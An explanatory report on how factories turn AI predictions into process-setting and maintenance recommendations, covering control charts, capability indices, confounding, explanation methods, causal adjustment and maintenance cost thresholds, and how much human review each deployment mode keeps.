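# Human oversight of AI-generated process recommendations in industrial quality control

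## How factories control quality and where AI recommendations enter

Industrial quality control means making products that meet their specification and finding those that do not. Factories have used statistics for this since the 1930s. More recently, they have added predictive models, which use process data to estimate outcomes such as the chance of a defect. Some systems now also recommend actions, such as changing a machine setting, sending the material to another machine, or servicing a tool. Human oversight means that people check these recommendations, accept or reject them, and are accountable for the results.

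### What a plant can set and what it can only measure

In plastic injection moulding, a machine melts granular plastic, injects it into a mould and holds it under pressure while it cools. A process parameter is any quantity that describes how this process runs. The plant can set some parameters directly, such as injection speed, mould temperature and the holding pressure that keeps the plastic packed as it shrinks. It can only measure others, such as the pressure inside the mould cavity, which a sensor records as a curve over each cycle.

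Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025) built a model around this division in *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control*. For each of two products, they tested all 27 combinations of three settings at three levels each and recorded ten cycles of cavity pressure at every combination. The model learned to compare two pressure curves and infer which change of settings would account for the difference. This step is necessary because operators can't set peak cavity pressure directly. If a model finds that a high peak goes with defective parts, they can't act on that finding until they know which setting changes the peak.

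*Online high-precision prediction method for injection molding product weight* (2025) lists four influences on part quality besides the settings: equipment stability, changes in the raw material, manual work and the production environment. The same settings can therefore produce parts of different quality on different days.

### Specification limits and control limits

Specification limits are the largest and smallest values that the customer or the design allows for a product characteristic. If a part falls outside these limits, the plant either scraps it or reworks it, using a further operation to bring it within them. The scrap rate is the share of parts produced that the plant discards. A plant can lower this rate just by reworking more parts, so the scrap rate needs to be read together with the amount of rework.

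The plant calculates control limits from the process's own variation, to judge whether the process has changed, and draws them on a control chart. A worker or an automatic gauge measures a few parts at intervals, and each result goes on the chart in time order. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes a chart with a centre line at the process mean and, by custom, an upper and a lower limit three standard deviations (σ, the usual measure of spread) away. If only chance affects the results and they follow the normal distribution, about 27 points in 10,000 fall outside the limits, so a point outside them is a reason to look for a cause, such as a worn tool or a new batch of material. A pattern among points inside the limits can also need explaining. NIST gives the example of 30 points, of which the first 25 lie above the centre line and the last five below it.

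Control limits and specification limits cannot replace each other. An article in Quality Magazine notes that an incapable process, one whose natural spread is too wide for the specification, can make unsatisfactory product even while its control chart shows that it is in control.

False alarms also accumulate. *Beyond the Statistics* (Schaeffers, 2026), written by a vendor of charting software, considers a company with 5,000 control charts. Each time every chart receives a new point, chance alone triggers an average of 13 or 14 alarms. Schaeffers argues that operators get used to these and begin to ignore the alarms that matter. The vendor's product addresses this by withholding operator alerts for processes that run far inside their specification. Donald Wheeler, an authority on control charts, objected in a comment under the article that people who treat a chart as a cue to adjust the process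 miss most of its value, which lies in finding the cause of a change. His objection also applies to AI recommendations, since many of them are adjustments, and adjusting a stable process in response to chance variation can make its output worse.

### Capability, with a worked example

Capability indices compare the spread of a process with the width of its specification. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives the two in commonest use, where USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits:

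Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = min(USL − mean, mean − LSL) / 3σ

Cp reflects only the spread of the process. Cpk also reflects how far the process is off centre, because it uses the distance from the mean to the nearer specification limit.

A moulded part might have a specified length of 50.00 ± 0.15 mm, so its limits are 49.85 and 50.15 mm. If the process has a mean of 50.03 mm and a standard deviation of 0.04 mm, Cp is 0.30 / 0.24, or 1.25. The upper limit is nearer, at 0.12 mm from the mean, so Cpk is 0.12 / 0.12, or 1.00. If the plant shifts the mean to 50.00 mm without changing the spread, both limits are 0.15 mm away and Cpk rises to 1.25. To raise Cpk further, the plant has to reduce the variation, because Cpk never exceeds Cp.

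Under a normal distribution, about 1,350 parts in a million fall outside the specification before the shift, nearly all of them too long, and about 180 in a million do after it.

The example also shows how the two kinds of limit differ. A control chart of individual parts from the uncentred process would have its limits at 49.91 and 50.15 mm. A part measuring 49.88 mm is good enough to ship, but it falls below the lower control limit, which is a signal that something has changed.

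All these figures assume that the process is stable and its output roughly normally distributed. An unstable process has no single mean or σ to put into the formulas. In June 2026 VDA (2026), the German automotive association, announced its first joint manual on statistical process control with AIAG, its North American counterpart. According to *release of aiag vda spc manual 1st edition*, a summary by the certification body DQS, a company whose control chart shows a special cause of variation may not report Cpk and must instead use the long-term performance indices Pp and Ppk. DQS expects many carmakers to give suppliers about two years to adopt the manual. NIST asks for at least 100 measurements in a capability study, because a Cpk estimated from a few parts can be far from the true value.

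The stability condition matters when judging an AI recommendation because changing a setting may shift the process. If it does, measurements from before and after the change do not belong in the same calculation.

### The people on the shop floor

Four jobs matter most here. The operator runs the machine. O*NET OnLine's *Molding, Coremaking, and Casting Machine Setters, Operators, and Tenders, Metal and Plastic*, from the US government's database of occupations, lists measuring and inspecting parts, regulating pressure, temperature and speed, and setting cycle times among the operator's tasks. The process engineer manages the production method. O*NET OnLine's *Manufacturing Engineers*, which covers process engineers, lists finding the root causes of failures, recommending changes in processing methods and designing tests of process capability. The quality engineer is responsible for the system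 of checks. ASQ's *Certified Quality Engineer*, from the American professional society for quality, lists inspection and testing procedures, measurement, statistical methods and audits. The maintenance technician services and repairs the machines, tools and sensors.

Operators make decisions as well as carry out orders. In the O*NET surveys, 43% of moulding and casting operators reported a lot of freedom to make decisions, compared with 31% of manufacturing engineers. But 53% of the operators also said that having the equipment set the pace was extremely important to their work, and 39% reported time pressure every day. An operator who receives a recommendation in the middle of a run has to divide their attention between the recommendation and the run.

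Suppose a system proposes a lower holding pressure to bring the 50.03 mm part back to centre. The operator can make the change in seconds. The process engineer is better placed to judge whether holding pressure is the real cause. The quality engineer knows whether the new value is inside the approved window, the range of settings that the plant, a customer or a regulator has already accepted for making the product. The maintenance technician may know that the pressure sensor has been unreliable since Tuesday.

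### From detecting a problem to acting on it

The term "AI in quality control" covers four separate steps. Detecting a problem means noticing that something has already gone wrong or changed, which a control chart or an inspection camera can do. Predicting a problem means estimating that it will happen, such as that the next hundred parts will probably drift over 50.15 mm. Recommending means naming an action, such as lowering the holding pressure by a specific amount. Taking the action means changing the setting on the machine.

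*Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (Moesmann and Pedersen, 2024) traces a similar progression to a 2010 IBM paper, which divided business analytics into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive kinds. A prescriptive system turns predictions into recommended or automatic actions, most typically by combining a machine-learning model with an optimisation routine that searches for the best option. Moesmann and Pedersen also note that the output can inform a human decision or be acted on fully automatically, so a system described as prescriptive may or may not leave the final decision to a person.

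A correct prediction can still lead to a wrong recommendation, because predicting a defect is different from knowing what would prevent it. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on one machine, line or factory often do poorly on another, and that industrial data are often noisy or incomplete. It adds that engineers find it hard to trust a model whose workings they cannot follow. Anyone who has to approve a change based on such a model faces all of these problems.

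### How much the system may do by itself

Plants can connect a prescriptive system to production in several ways, which differ in what happens between the recommendation and the machine.

In shadow mode, the system runs on live data and records its recommendations, but nobody on the line sees them and nobody acts on them. Engineers can compare the recommendations with what the operators did and with the resulting parts, but they cannot directly observe what would have happened if someone had followed the recommendations.

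In advisory mode, the system shows its recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it. For the moulded part, the operator reads "lower holding pressure", considers it, and either turns the dial or leaves it alone. In a variant, approval of each change, the system prepares the new setting and sends it to the machine once a person agrees. The person still makes the decision, but agreeing takes only one tap, so they lose the chance to notice a mistake while adjusting the dial.

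In a closed loop, the system changes settings without a person approving each change. Plants that allow this can add limits, such as the edges of the approved window, a maximum step size, or a condition under which the system stops and calls someone. *Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding* (2026), which covers automatic tuning of moulding-machine controllers, suggests limiting how far cavity pressure may overshoot. People still oversee a closed loop by choosing the limits and reviewing the results.

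Approved limits do not catch every error. Yan and colleagues rule out full closed-loop control in their own moulding application because a dirty sensor can produce a pressure curve that looks exactly like the result of too much holding pressure. A system that responded by lowering the pressure might stay within the limits at every step while spoiling a sound process. The correct response is to clean the sensor, but someone has to realize that the sensor is at fault.

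### How mature the newest systems are

Factories have used conventional predictive models for years. The newest systems use foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed published research on agents built on these models, which interpret a situation and select and carry out actions. From 2,341 records they kept 88 publications that described a concrete application, and they graded each by technology readiness level, a nine-step scale that originated at NASA.

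| Readiness level | What it covers | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 (15.9%) |
| 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 (75.0%) |
| 7–9 | System prototype to operational use | 8 (9.1%) |

The top band begins with prototypes, so the 9.1% is not the share of systems in daily production. Only 19 of the 88 publications concern production and manufacturing control; the others deal with power grids, engineering design, logistics and similar fields. Of the 230 purposes that Henkel and colleagues coded, helping a user was the most frequent, with 71, while control had 23. On this evidence, the typical system is an assistant at the prototype stage, which is closer to advisory mode than to a closed loop.

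The review probably understates what companies are doing. Henkel and colleagues note that firms may keep working systems confidential, and that they often had to infer the readiness level from how a paper described its tests. Their search also ended on 8 September 2025, and the underlying models have improved considerably since then. The most common limitation in these papers is that the tests took place in simulations, laboratories or single sites, which more capable models would not by themselves change. Human oversight, including review gates where a person must approve an action, appears mostly as planned future work, where it accounts for seven of the 98 mentions.

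A plant that wants to use such recommendations has three problems that a better predictive model would not fully solve. The first is feasibility. The plant must determine whether a proposed change is possible and permitted, and whether it would have the intended effect at an acceptable cost. The second is trust. People should accept the recommendations that are right and reject those that are wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. A high acceptance rate (the share of recommendations that people carry out) does not prove appropriate reliance, because an operator who approves everything also approves every mistake. The third is accountability. If the holding pressure is lowered and a shift's worth of parts comes out too short, somebody has to answer for it. That could be the operator who approved the change, the engineer who set the limits, the manager who deployed the system or the company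 that sold it.

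## Turning a defect prediction into a recommended parameter change

Engineers get a recommendation from a predictive model by using it to compare possible settings for the next batch. They first fit the model to past records of settings, conditions and quality. They then hold fixed the conditions they cannot change, such as the weather or the product on order. A search program varies the settings, computes the predicted quality for each combination, and returns the best combination or a range of good ones.

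### Searching a model of the process

Thomas, Bril El Haouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Using a Classifier Ensemble for Proactive Quality Monitoring and Control*, followed these steps on a robotic lacquering line at a furniture factory. Their 2,270 records covered eleven factors that experts considered relevant to one defect, a stain on the back of the panel. Three described the surroundings (temperature, humidity and air pressure), and the rest described the job and how the line ran. The final model combined the votes of 24 smaller models on whether the defect would occur. On 1,068 records kept out of the training, it was right 92.3% of the time, but it missed 44 of the 127 records that had the stain. Because most records had no stain, a model that never predicted one would have been right 88% of the time.

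Thomas and colleagues searched for settings that lowered the predicted risk by running the models on 1,000 combinations, made up of ten levels for each of three settings, with the surroundings and the job held at typical values. They compared the average prediction at each level of a setting with the overall average, which gave them a range for each setting: a basis weight (the amount of lacquer per unit of area) between 96 and 135, a drying time between 280 and 1,660 minutes, and a load factor below 4. Physical trials on this scale would be unrealistic because the conditions change every two or three minutes and each change requires a new search.

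The company chose not to introduce the automatic search because it wanted to keep people involved in the decision. Its operators enter a setting, see the predicted risk of each type of defect about 12 seconds later, and try another setting if the risk is too high. This gives operators more control but doesn't make the predictions more reliable. With either method, somebody acts on a prediction for a setting that the line may never have run under those conditions.

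A search can also aim for consistency. Sadati, Chinnam and Zafar Nezhad (2017), in *Observational Data-Driven Modeling and Optimization of Manufacturing Processes*, worked with a tyre maker that wanted a rubber compound with a viscosity of 65 units. With one setting x and one condition z that nobody controls, such as humidity, their kind of model reduces to

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x² + b₃z + b₄xz + error

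Here a one-unit change in z changes the viscosity by b₃ + b₄x, so the effect of humidity depends on the setting. The variance of the output is (b₃ + b₄x)²σz² + σ², where σz² is the variance of z and σ² is the variance of the error. The best setting keeps the average at the target while bringing b₃ + b₄x as close to zero as possible. This can raise Cp by making the process less sensitive to humidity.

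Sadati and colleagues used 214 past observations to find settings with a mean viscosity of 64.4 and a variance of 18.7. Two standard methods of choosing which variables to control led to variances of 33.7 and 27.6. The article describes no production run at any of these settings, so the figures appear to be the fitted models' estimates. Sadati and colleagues also caution that the quality of the results is limited by the coverage of the past data.

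### Looking up what worked before

A simpler approach is to find past periods when the machine was in a similar condition and recommend the settings that went with good quality. Banerjee, Forkan and colleagues (2021), in *An IIoT machine model for achieving consistency in product quality*, did this for an evaporator that thickens yeast for the spread Vegemite. They used six months of data from 23 sensors and 7 settings. A decision tree divided the records into states, meaning ranges of values that tended to go with similar quality. Each state's "goodness" score was the share of its records that came from production runs meeting the target. The system finds the states that match the evaporator's current condition and recommends the settings from the highest-scoring one.

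In one example, the system recommends a pressure between 104.5 and 112.5 and rates 95.06 to 104.5 as unlikely to meet the target. In another, at a different temperature and density, it recommends 95.06 to 104.5, an adjustment that a fixed recipe could not make.

The weakness of this method is that it ignores how often a state occurred when choosing a recommendation. If a setting really succeeds 70% of the time and the plant has used it in only three runs, there is a 34% chance that all three succeeded. It would then have a perfect score and rank ahead of a setting that succeeded in 270 of 300 runs. Banerjee and colleagues calculate how common each state is, but they use this figure to predict quality, not to choose settings. They tested the predictions on a seventh month of data but give only examples for the recommendations.

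### Reading an explanation as advice

SHAP is a feature attribution method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. If the average predicted scrap rate is 4% and the prediction for this batch is 7%, SHAP might assign 2 of the 3 extra points to melt temperature and 1 to cycle time. These values are not a list of settings to change, because some inputs are quantities that the plant can only measure. Even for an input that the plant can set, the SHAP value describes how the model used it, not what would happen if somebody changed it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the conditions for reading such values causally are still restrictive, and an input can receive credit for the effect of an unrecorded cause.

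Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can go wrong with only two inputs. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Carbohydrates (C) and diabetes (Y) both raise the glucose reading (G), but this one breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. The Shapley value of C, the quantity behind SHAP, is the average of two differences:

½(E[Y | C] − E[Y]) + ½(E[Y | C, G] − E[Y | G])

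E[Y | C] is the probability of diabetes given what the patient ate, and the other terms are read the same way. The first difference is zero because breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. The second is negative after a large breakfast because the food accounts for a high reading, which makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Breakfast is therefore a valid input for predicting diabetes, even though eating more would not prevent it.

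In a moulding plant, a mould may run hot because an operator turned up the heater or because a cooling channel is blocked. If blocked channels cause warped parts, a model can correctly predict less warping in a hot mould when the heater setting is high, because a blockage is then less likely. An operator who took this prediction as advice to turn up the heater would leave the channel blocked.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP to the recommendation itself. An optimiser chooses the pressure and speed of rolls that crush ore, and SHAP estimates how much each change in the ore or the production targets contributed to the difference between two recommendations. In one example, with figures altered for confidentiality, the recommended pressure drops by 3 bar. A coarser product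 target accounts for a reduction of about 3.5 bar, and coarser ore adds back about 0.5 bar. A language model puts this breakdown into words but does not set the recommended values.

Three experts found the explanations helpful in an informal review. The attributions also agreed almost perfectly with those from a slower method, but this agreement only checks the calculation. If the optimiser's model of the crushing process is wrong, the operator gets a bad recommendation even though its explanation is accurate.

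### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the inputs that would change the model's output, for example from "defect" to "no defect". This makes it closer to an instruction than a SHAP value is. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) adds that the change should be actionable, meaning one the user can make, such as a borrower reducing their debt but not their age. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) applies this approach to retuning a controller, searching for the smallest change from the current tuning that turns a failed specification into a passed one.

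The smallest change that alters a prediction disturbs production least, but it usually falls right at the boundary between "defect" and "no defect", where a slight error in the model is enough to make the advice useless. A counterfactual may also change one input and leave the others as they were, which the machine often can't do. If an operator raises the holding pressure, for example, the cavity pressure changes too. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) lists causality among the eight qualities that researchers ask of counterfactuals, along with plausibility and actionability. A counterfactual can therefore be valid, meaning that it changes the model's output, without any evidence that the change would work on the machine.

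### Language-model agents

Language-model agents let an operator ask for advice in ordinary language, and the agents then use other tools to find it. *IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built for injection moulding. One module breaks the question into steps, another carries them out, and a third checks whether the results answer the question and requests a new plan if they don't. The system can use a troubleshooting table, a 227-page machine manual, an internet search and a model that generates settings.

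The table and the generator produce different kinds of advice. For a given defect, the table lists which settings to raise or lower and in what order of priority. It draws on expert interviews and industry guides, so it contains some knowledge of what happened when people changed settings. The generator was trained on production data. It takes the temperature and humidity of the factory and the machine and produces 64 candidate sets of ten values, covering injection speeds, pressures, positions and hold time. A second model estimates each candidate's chance of producing a good part, and the system recommends the one with the highest estimate.

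Experts graded the answers out of 10. With GPT-4o, the strongest language model tested, answers scored 9.2 on questions that needed both the generator and the table, and 5.4 on questions that needed the generator and an internet search. On the simpler questions, an automated grader's scores for the GPT-4o version had a correlation of −0.14 with the experts' scores, so it was no substitute for them.

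GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model would probably choose and combine the tools better, but it would not improve the settings, because the generator produces them. The experts also graded written answers rather than moulded parts, although Lee, Kim and colleagues mention separate validation experiments for the generator.

### How an accurate prediction can give a harmful instruction

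Most of these methods learn from records of what operators did. Operators choose settings for reasons that often affect quality as well, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose a moulding plant receives resin that is sometimes damp, and damp resin causes more scrap. High pressure reduces scrap with both damp and dry resin. The operators know damp resin is difficult, so they use high pressure on 80% of the damp batches but only 10% of the dry ones. The plant has run 500 batches of each.

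| Resin | Batches at low pressure | Scrap at low pressure | Batches at high pressure | Scrap at high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | 100 | 8% | 400 | 6% |
| Dry | 450 | 3% | 50 | 2% |
| All | 550 | 3.9% | 450 | 5.6% |

At 100 parts per batch, the high-pressure batches produced 2,500 scrapped parts out of 45,000 (2,400 from damp resin and 100 from dry). The low-pressure batches produced 2,150 out of 55,000 (800 from damp resin and 1,350 from dry). High pressure looks worse overall because the operators used it mostly on the difficult, damp resin.

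A model given the pressure but not the moisture will predict 5.6% scrap at high pressure and 3.9% at low pressure. These predictions are accurate as long as operators keep choosing the pressure in the same way, but they fail when the plant acts on them. Switching every batch to low pressure raises the overall scrap rate from 4.65% to 5.5%, while switching every batch to high pressure lowers it to 4.0%. Testing the model on more past data would not reveal the problem, because operators chose the pressure in the same way when those data were collected.

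Recording the moisture solves the problem for a model that compares the two pressures within each kind of resin, but not for a method that only imitates the settings that produced good parts. About 90% of the good parts from dry resin were made at low pressure because operators usually run dry resin that way. A generator trained to reproduce those settings would mostly propose low pressure, even though high pressure gives less scrap. This is one reason to score the candidates separately, as IM-Chat does.

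### Why a search tends to find the model's errors

A search for the best predicted setting can fail even without confounding. Every model predicts too much scrap at some settings and too little at others. A program that picks the setting with the lowest predicted scrap is therefore more likely to pick one where the prediction is too low.

In a simple example, a model predicts scrap rates for 64 candidate settings that would all produce 4% scrap. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, and they average zero with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of the 64 predictions will then be about 2.8% on average. Whoever follows the recommendation will expect to cut scrap by 1.2 points and will get no improvement. Searching more candidates increases the expected shortfall. Real errors are rarely independent, so the size of the effect will differ from this example.

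A model's errors are usually largest where the plant has the least data. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing*, fitted models to equal-sized samples from a test function with many peaks and dips. A search using these models found the true optimum when the sample points formed an even grid across the whole range, but could settle on a worse solution when the points were random or clustered, even though the models fitted their data closely. Factory data tend to resemble the clustered points because plants collect most of their data within their established operating window.

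One safeguard is to compare several models. Thomas and colleagues plotted the highest and lowest results from their models at every level of a setting, so that an engineer could see where the models disagreed. But because the models were all trained on the same records, they may give the same wrong answer where those records have a gap. It is safer to re-estimate the benefit of the chosen setting from data not used in the search, or to try the setting on the machine. It also helps to keep the search close to settings used in past operation.

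### Adjusting for recorded causes

The remedy for confounding in the resin example is to compare defect rates at the two pressures separately for damp and dry resin, then average each pressure's rates, weighting each kind of resin by its share of production. The adjusted defect rate is 4.0% at high pressure and 5.5% at low pressure.

The calculation assumes that the plant recorded everything that influenced both the choice of pressure and the scrap rate, and that it used both pressures on both kinds of resin, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the operators had used high pressure on every damp batch, nobody could tell from the records how damp resin behaves at low pressure. Engineers also need to avoid adjusting for consequences of the setting, such as cavity pressure, because that would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

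*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) presents a method for identifying which recorded variables contribute most to confounding. According to the paper, the result does not prove that the plant has recorded enough variables.

*Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2024) applies adjustment to real data on rework decisions at the semiconductor manufacturer ams OSRAM. To make white LEDs, the factory sprays phosphor onto panels of 784 blue chips. An operator then decides whether to add a corrective layer, based on the panel's average colour and the number of invalid measurements. Too little phosphor leaves the colour short of its target, but adding too much cannot be undone. The factory learns the yield, the share of usable chips, only after the later production stages and a final inspection of every chip.

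The data covered 69,046 panels of one product. Schwarz and colleagues removed those where the decision was obvious, which left 47,582 panels in a range where operators sometimes reworked a panel by adding a layer and sometimes didn't. Operators tended to rework the panels that were already worse, so in a simple comparison rework appeared to lower the yield by 5.8 percentage points. After adjustment, reworking every panel would raise the yield by an estimated 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.5. For the panels that operators did rework, the estimated gain was 4.2 points.

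The method, double machine learning, uses two models. One predicts the yield g with rework (1) and without it (0), given the panel's measurements and the factory's workload, X. The other predicts the probability m that an operator would rework such a panel. With A equal to 1 if the operator did rework it and 0 if not, and Y as the actual yield, each panel gets the score

g(1,X) − g(0,X) + A(Y − g(1,X))/m(X) − (1 − A)(Y − g(0,X))/(1 − m(X))

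The first two terms are the predicted gain from rework. The other terms correct that prediction using the actual yield, and the correction is larger when the operator made an unusual decision for that kind of panel. Suppose the models predict a yield of 90% with rework and 88% without, and a 20% chance of rework. If the operator reworks the panel and the yield is 91%, the score is (90 − 88) + (91 − 90)/0.2, or 7 percentage points. A single score is very noisy, but the average over many panels estimates the effect of rework. To avoid overfitting, Schwarz and colleagues split the data into five parts and scored each part with models fitted to the other four.

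They used 70% of the data to derive rules for when to rework a panel and the remaining 30% to evaluate them. The simplest rule used only the main colour measurement. Leaving aside the cost of rework, it would raise yield by an estimated 3.1 points compared with never reworking a panel, and the weakest of the four rules would raise it by 1.9. The operators' own decisions raised it by 0.7 points over the same baseline, or 0.5 according to the article's text. The rules would therefore improve on existing practice by roughly 1.2 to 2.4 points. These estimates apply only to the panels where the decision was not obvious, and they come from past data, not a live trial.

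Schwarz and colleagues also asked how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to reduce the estimated value of the rules to zero. It would have to reach between 9% and 17%, depending on the rule, on a scale of how much it helps to explain both the yield and the rework decision. For comparison, they left out variables they had recorded. On the same scale, the secondary colour measurements, which mostly reflect random fluctuations in the process, scored about 6% for the yield and 7% for the decision. They consider an unrecorded cause of even that strength highly unlikely. Their judgement is plausible because the operators saw so little information about each panel, though an operator might also have known something about the state of the spray gun.

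The study was possible only because operators made different decisions about similar panels. If a plant always follows its system's recommendations, later data will not show what would have happened otherwise, and engineers will find it harder to notice when a rule has stopped working.

### Causal graphs and planned experiments

A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, helps engineers decide which variables to adjust for. Martin and Haufe use one to correct the Shapley value in their breakfast example. They calculate how likely diabetes would be if somebody set a patient's glucose reading to a certain value, rather than how likely it is in patients who happen to have that reading. Breakfast then no longer gets credit for preventing diabetes. Their method assumes that the arrows are right, there are no hidden common causes, and the graph has no loops. Factories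 often have loops because operators and controllers respond to the quality of earlier parts. The graph then has to show each variable separately at different times.

Past data may not show the effect of changing some settings. Schwarz and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually hold a recipe's parameters constant once a product is in full production. If the holding pressure has always been the same, no statistical adjustment can reveal the effect of changing it.

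In a planned experiment, engineers vary the settings deliberately. If the moulding plant chose the pressure for each batch by tossing a coin, damp and dry resin would each be divided about equally between high and low pressure. The plain averages would then be near 4.0% and 5.5%, even if nobody had measured the moisture. Predictive models can help engineers choose what to test. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 2022 study that Senoner and others carried out at Hitachi ABB, in which a model's attributions led to a change in machine routing that reduced yield variation.

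Sadati and colleagues acknowledge that planned experiments give more confidence than routine data, but note that they can disrupt production and cost too much. The results of an experiment also hold only for the range of settings and the conditions that the plant tested. An experiment that used only dry resin would have found that high pressure gives a benefit of 1 point, but the benefit with damp resin is 2 points.

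## Turning a wear or failure prediction into a maintenance order

Some models predict the condition of the machine instead of the quality of the part. They estimate how worn a cutting tool is, or how long a bearing can keep working before it fails (its remaining useful life). The resulting recommendation is usually a maintenance order, which names a machine, a task, a priority and a date. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of the field, describes this step as the last stage of predictive maintenance, in which planners fit the work around costs, spare parts, available resources and the production schedule.

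### How high the risk has to be

Let p be the probability that a machine fails before the next chance to service it, C the cost of a failure and m the cost of maintenance. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C, and maintaining the machine now costs m. Maintenance therefore pays when

p × C > m, or p > m / C

If a failure costs $40,000 in lost production, scrap and emergency repairs, and maintenance costs $2,000, the threshold for ordering maintenance is a 5% probability of failure. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) puts the cost of unplanned downtime at typically 20 to 100 times that of preventive maintenance, which corresponds to thresholds between 5% and 1%. A system using these thresholds will therefore often recommend work on a machine that would probably have kept running.

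The calculation assumes that maintenance prevents the failure. If maintenance works only four times in five, the threshold rises to 6.25%. The calculation also needs a calibrated probability, meaning that about 5% of the machines given a 5% risk fail. Many models produce a score that ranks machines correctly but isn't a probability.

The time window matters too. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk of failure over the next four weeks, and the plant can service the machine every weekend. If the risk is the same each week, it is 2.6% for the coming week, which is below the 5% threshold, so the order can wait. Comparing the four-week figure with the threshold would have triggered the order too early.

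The simple rule treats the $2,000 as money that the plant saves by waiting. This is true of a repair that a healthy machine would never need, but a cutting tool has to be replaced eventually, so waiting only postpones the expense. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, note that the simple threshold can perform poorly. They compare replacing a part now with replacing it at the next opportunity, and recommend replacing it now if

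c × Δt < p × [C − m + c × (Δt − L)]

Here Δt is the time until the next opportunity, c is the long-run average cost of replacements and failures per unit of time, and L is how long the part would last on average if it failed before that opportunity. If c is $200 a week, Δt is one week and L is half a week, the left side is $200 and the bracket is $38,100, so the threshold is about 0.5%, a tenth of the simple threshold. In tests on simulated component lives and a standard aircraft-engine dataset, this rule did about as well as rules tuned to the data. The plant still has to estimate c, for example from the ages at which earlier tools failed.

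### Choosing the task, the priority and the date

A technician can't tell from a failure prediction alone what work to do. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a handbook United Airlines produced for the US Department of Defense, divides scheduled maintenance into four tasks: inspecting an item for early signs of failure, overhauling it before an age limit, discarding it before an age limit, and checking for failures that the operating crew would not notice. Inspection is often the best first response to a prediction because it costs less than replacement and may show which part is at fault.

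Choosing a repair automatically is harder. *Industrial-Grade Smart Troubleshooting through Causal Technical Language Processing* (Trilla and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype at the train maker Alstom that proposes repairs based on past maintenance records. On average, it identified the root cause more than 80% of the time. But for one tram brake fault, the most likely of 302 repair categories had a probability of less than 6%. The system first suggested checking and replacing bolts, while the technicians had worked on the proximity switches and their wiring. As with IM-Chat, a newer language model would not improve the choice, because a separate statistical model makes it.

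Priority should reflect the consequences of a failure as well as its probability. If two jobs cost the same, an 8% risk of a $40,000 failure (an expected loss of $3,200) comes before a 30% risk of a $10,000 failure (an expected loss of $3,000). Nowlan and Heap apply this cost comparison only when the consequences are economic. If a failure could injure someone, they require either maintenance that reduces the risk to an acceptable level or a redesign.

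The maintenance date depends partly on spare parts. Koutas and Straub set the threshold for ordering a spare at the weekly cost of storing it divided by the weekly cost of being without it. If these costs are $50 and $5,000, the plant should order the spare once there is more than a 1% chance that the old part will fail before the new one could arrive. When delivery takes a long time, the order can be due well before the replacement.

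The production schedule also changes the threshold. If the line will stop on Thursday for a product change, the job might cost $800 instead of $2,000, and it is then worth doing once the risk reaches 2%. Nowlan and Heap report that airlines group tasks for a similar reason and accept doing some of them slightly too often. They also warn that an order can look worthwhile by itself but be impractical because it adds work to a shop already short of parts and tools.

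Software can assemble much of this information for a planner. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a language-model system inside a maintenance-management program. The system summarises a machine's condition and lists actions in order of priority. It is advisory and triggers no actions itself.

### Why most alarms can be false and still worth acting on

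Suppose that 1% of machine-weeks would end in a failure if nobody intervened. A model raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks, and also in 5% of the weeks when the machine would have been fine. In 10,000 machine-weeks, roughly a year's operation for 200 machines, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine would fail | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Machine would not fail | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
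| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are true. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for this share, called precision:

precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of weeks that would end in failure, t is the share of failures that the model catches and f is the false-alarm rate. Because failures are rare, a small f applied to thousands of healthy weeks produces more alarms than a high t applied to a hundred bad ones. For 90% of the alarms to be true in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

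Acting on every alarm still saves money, because 15% of the alarms are true, well above the 5% threshold. With no maintenance, the 100 failures would cost $4 million. Answering all 585 alarms costs $1.17 million, and the ten missed failures cost another $400,000, for a total of $1.57 million. Answering every alarm would save money until the false-alarm rate reached about 17%, when only one alarm in 20 would be true.

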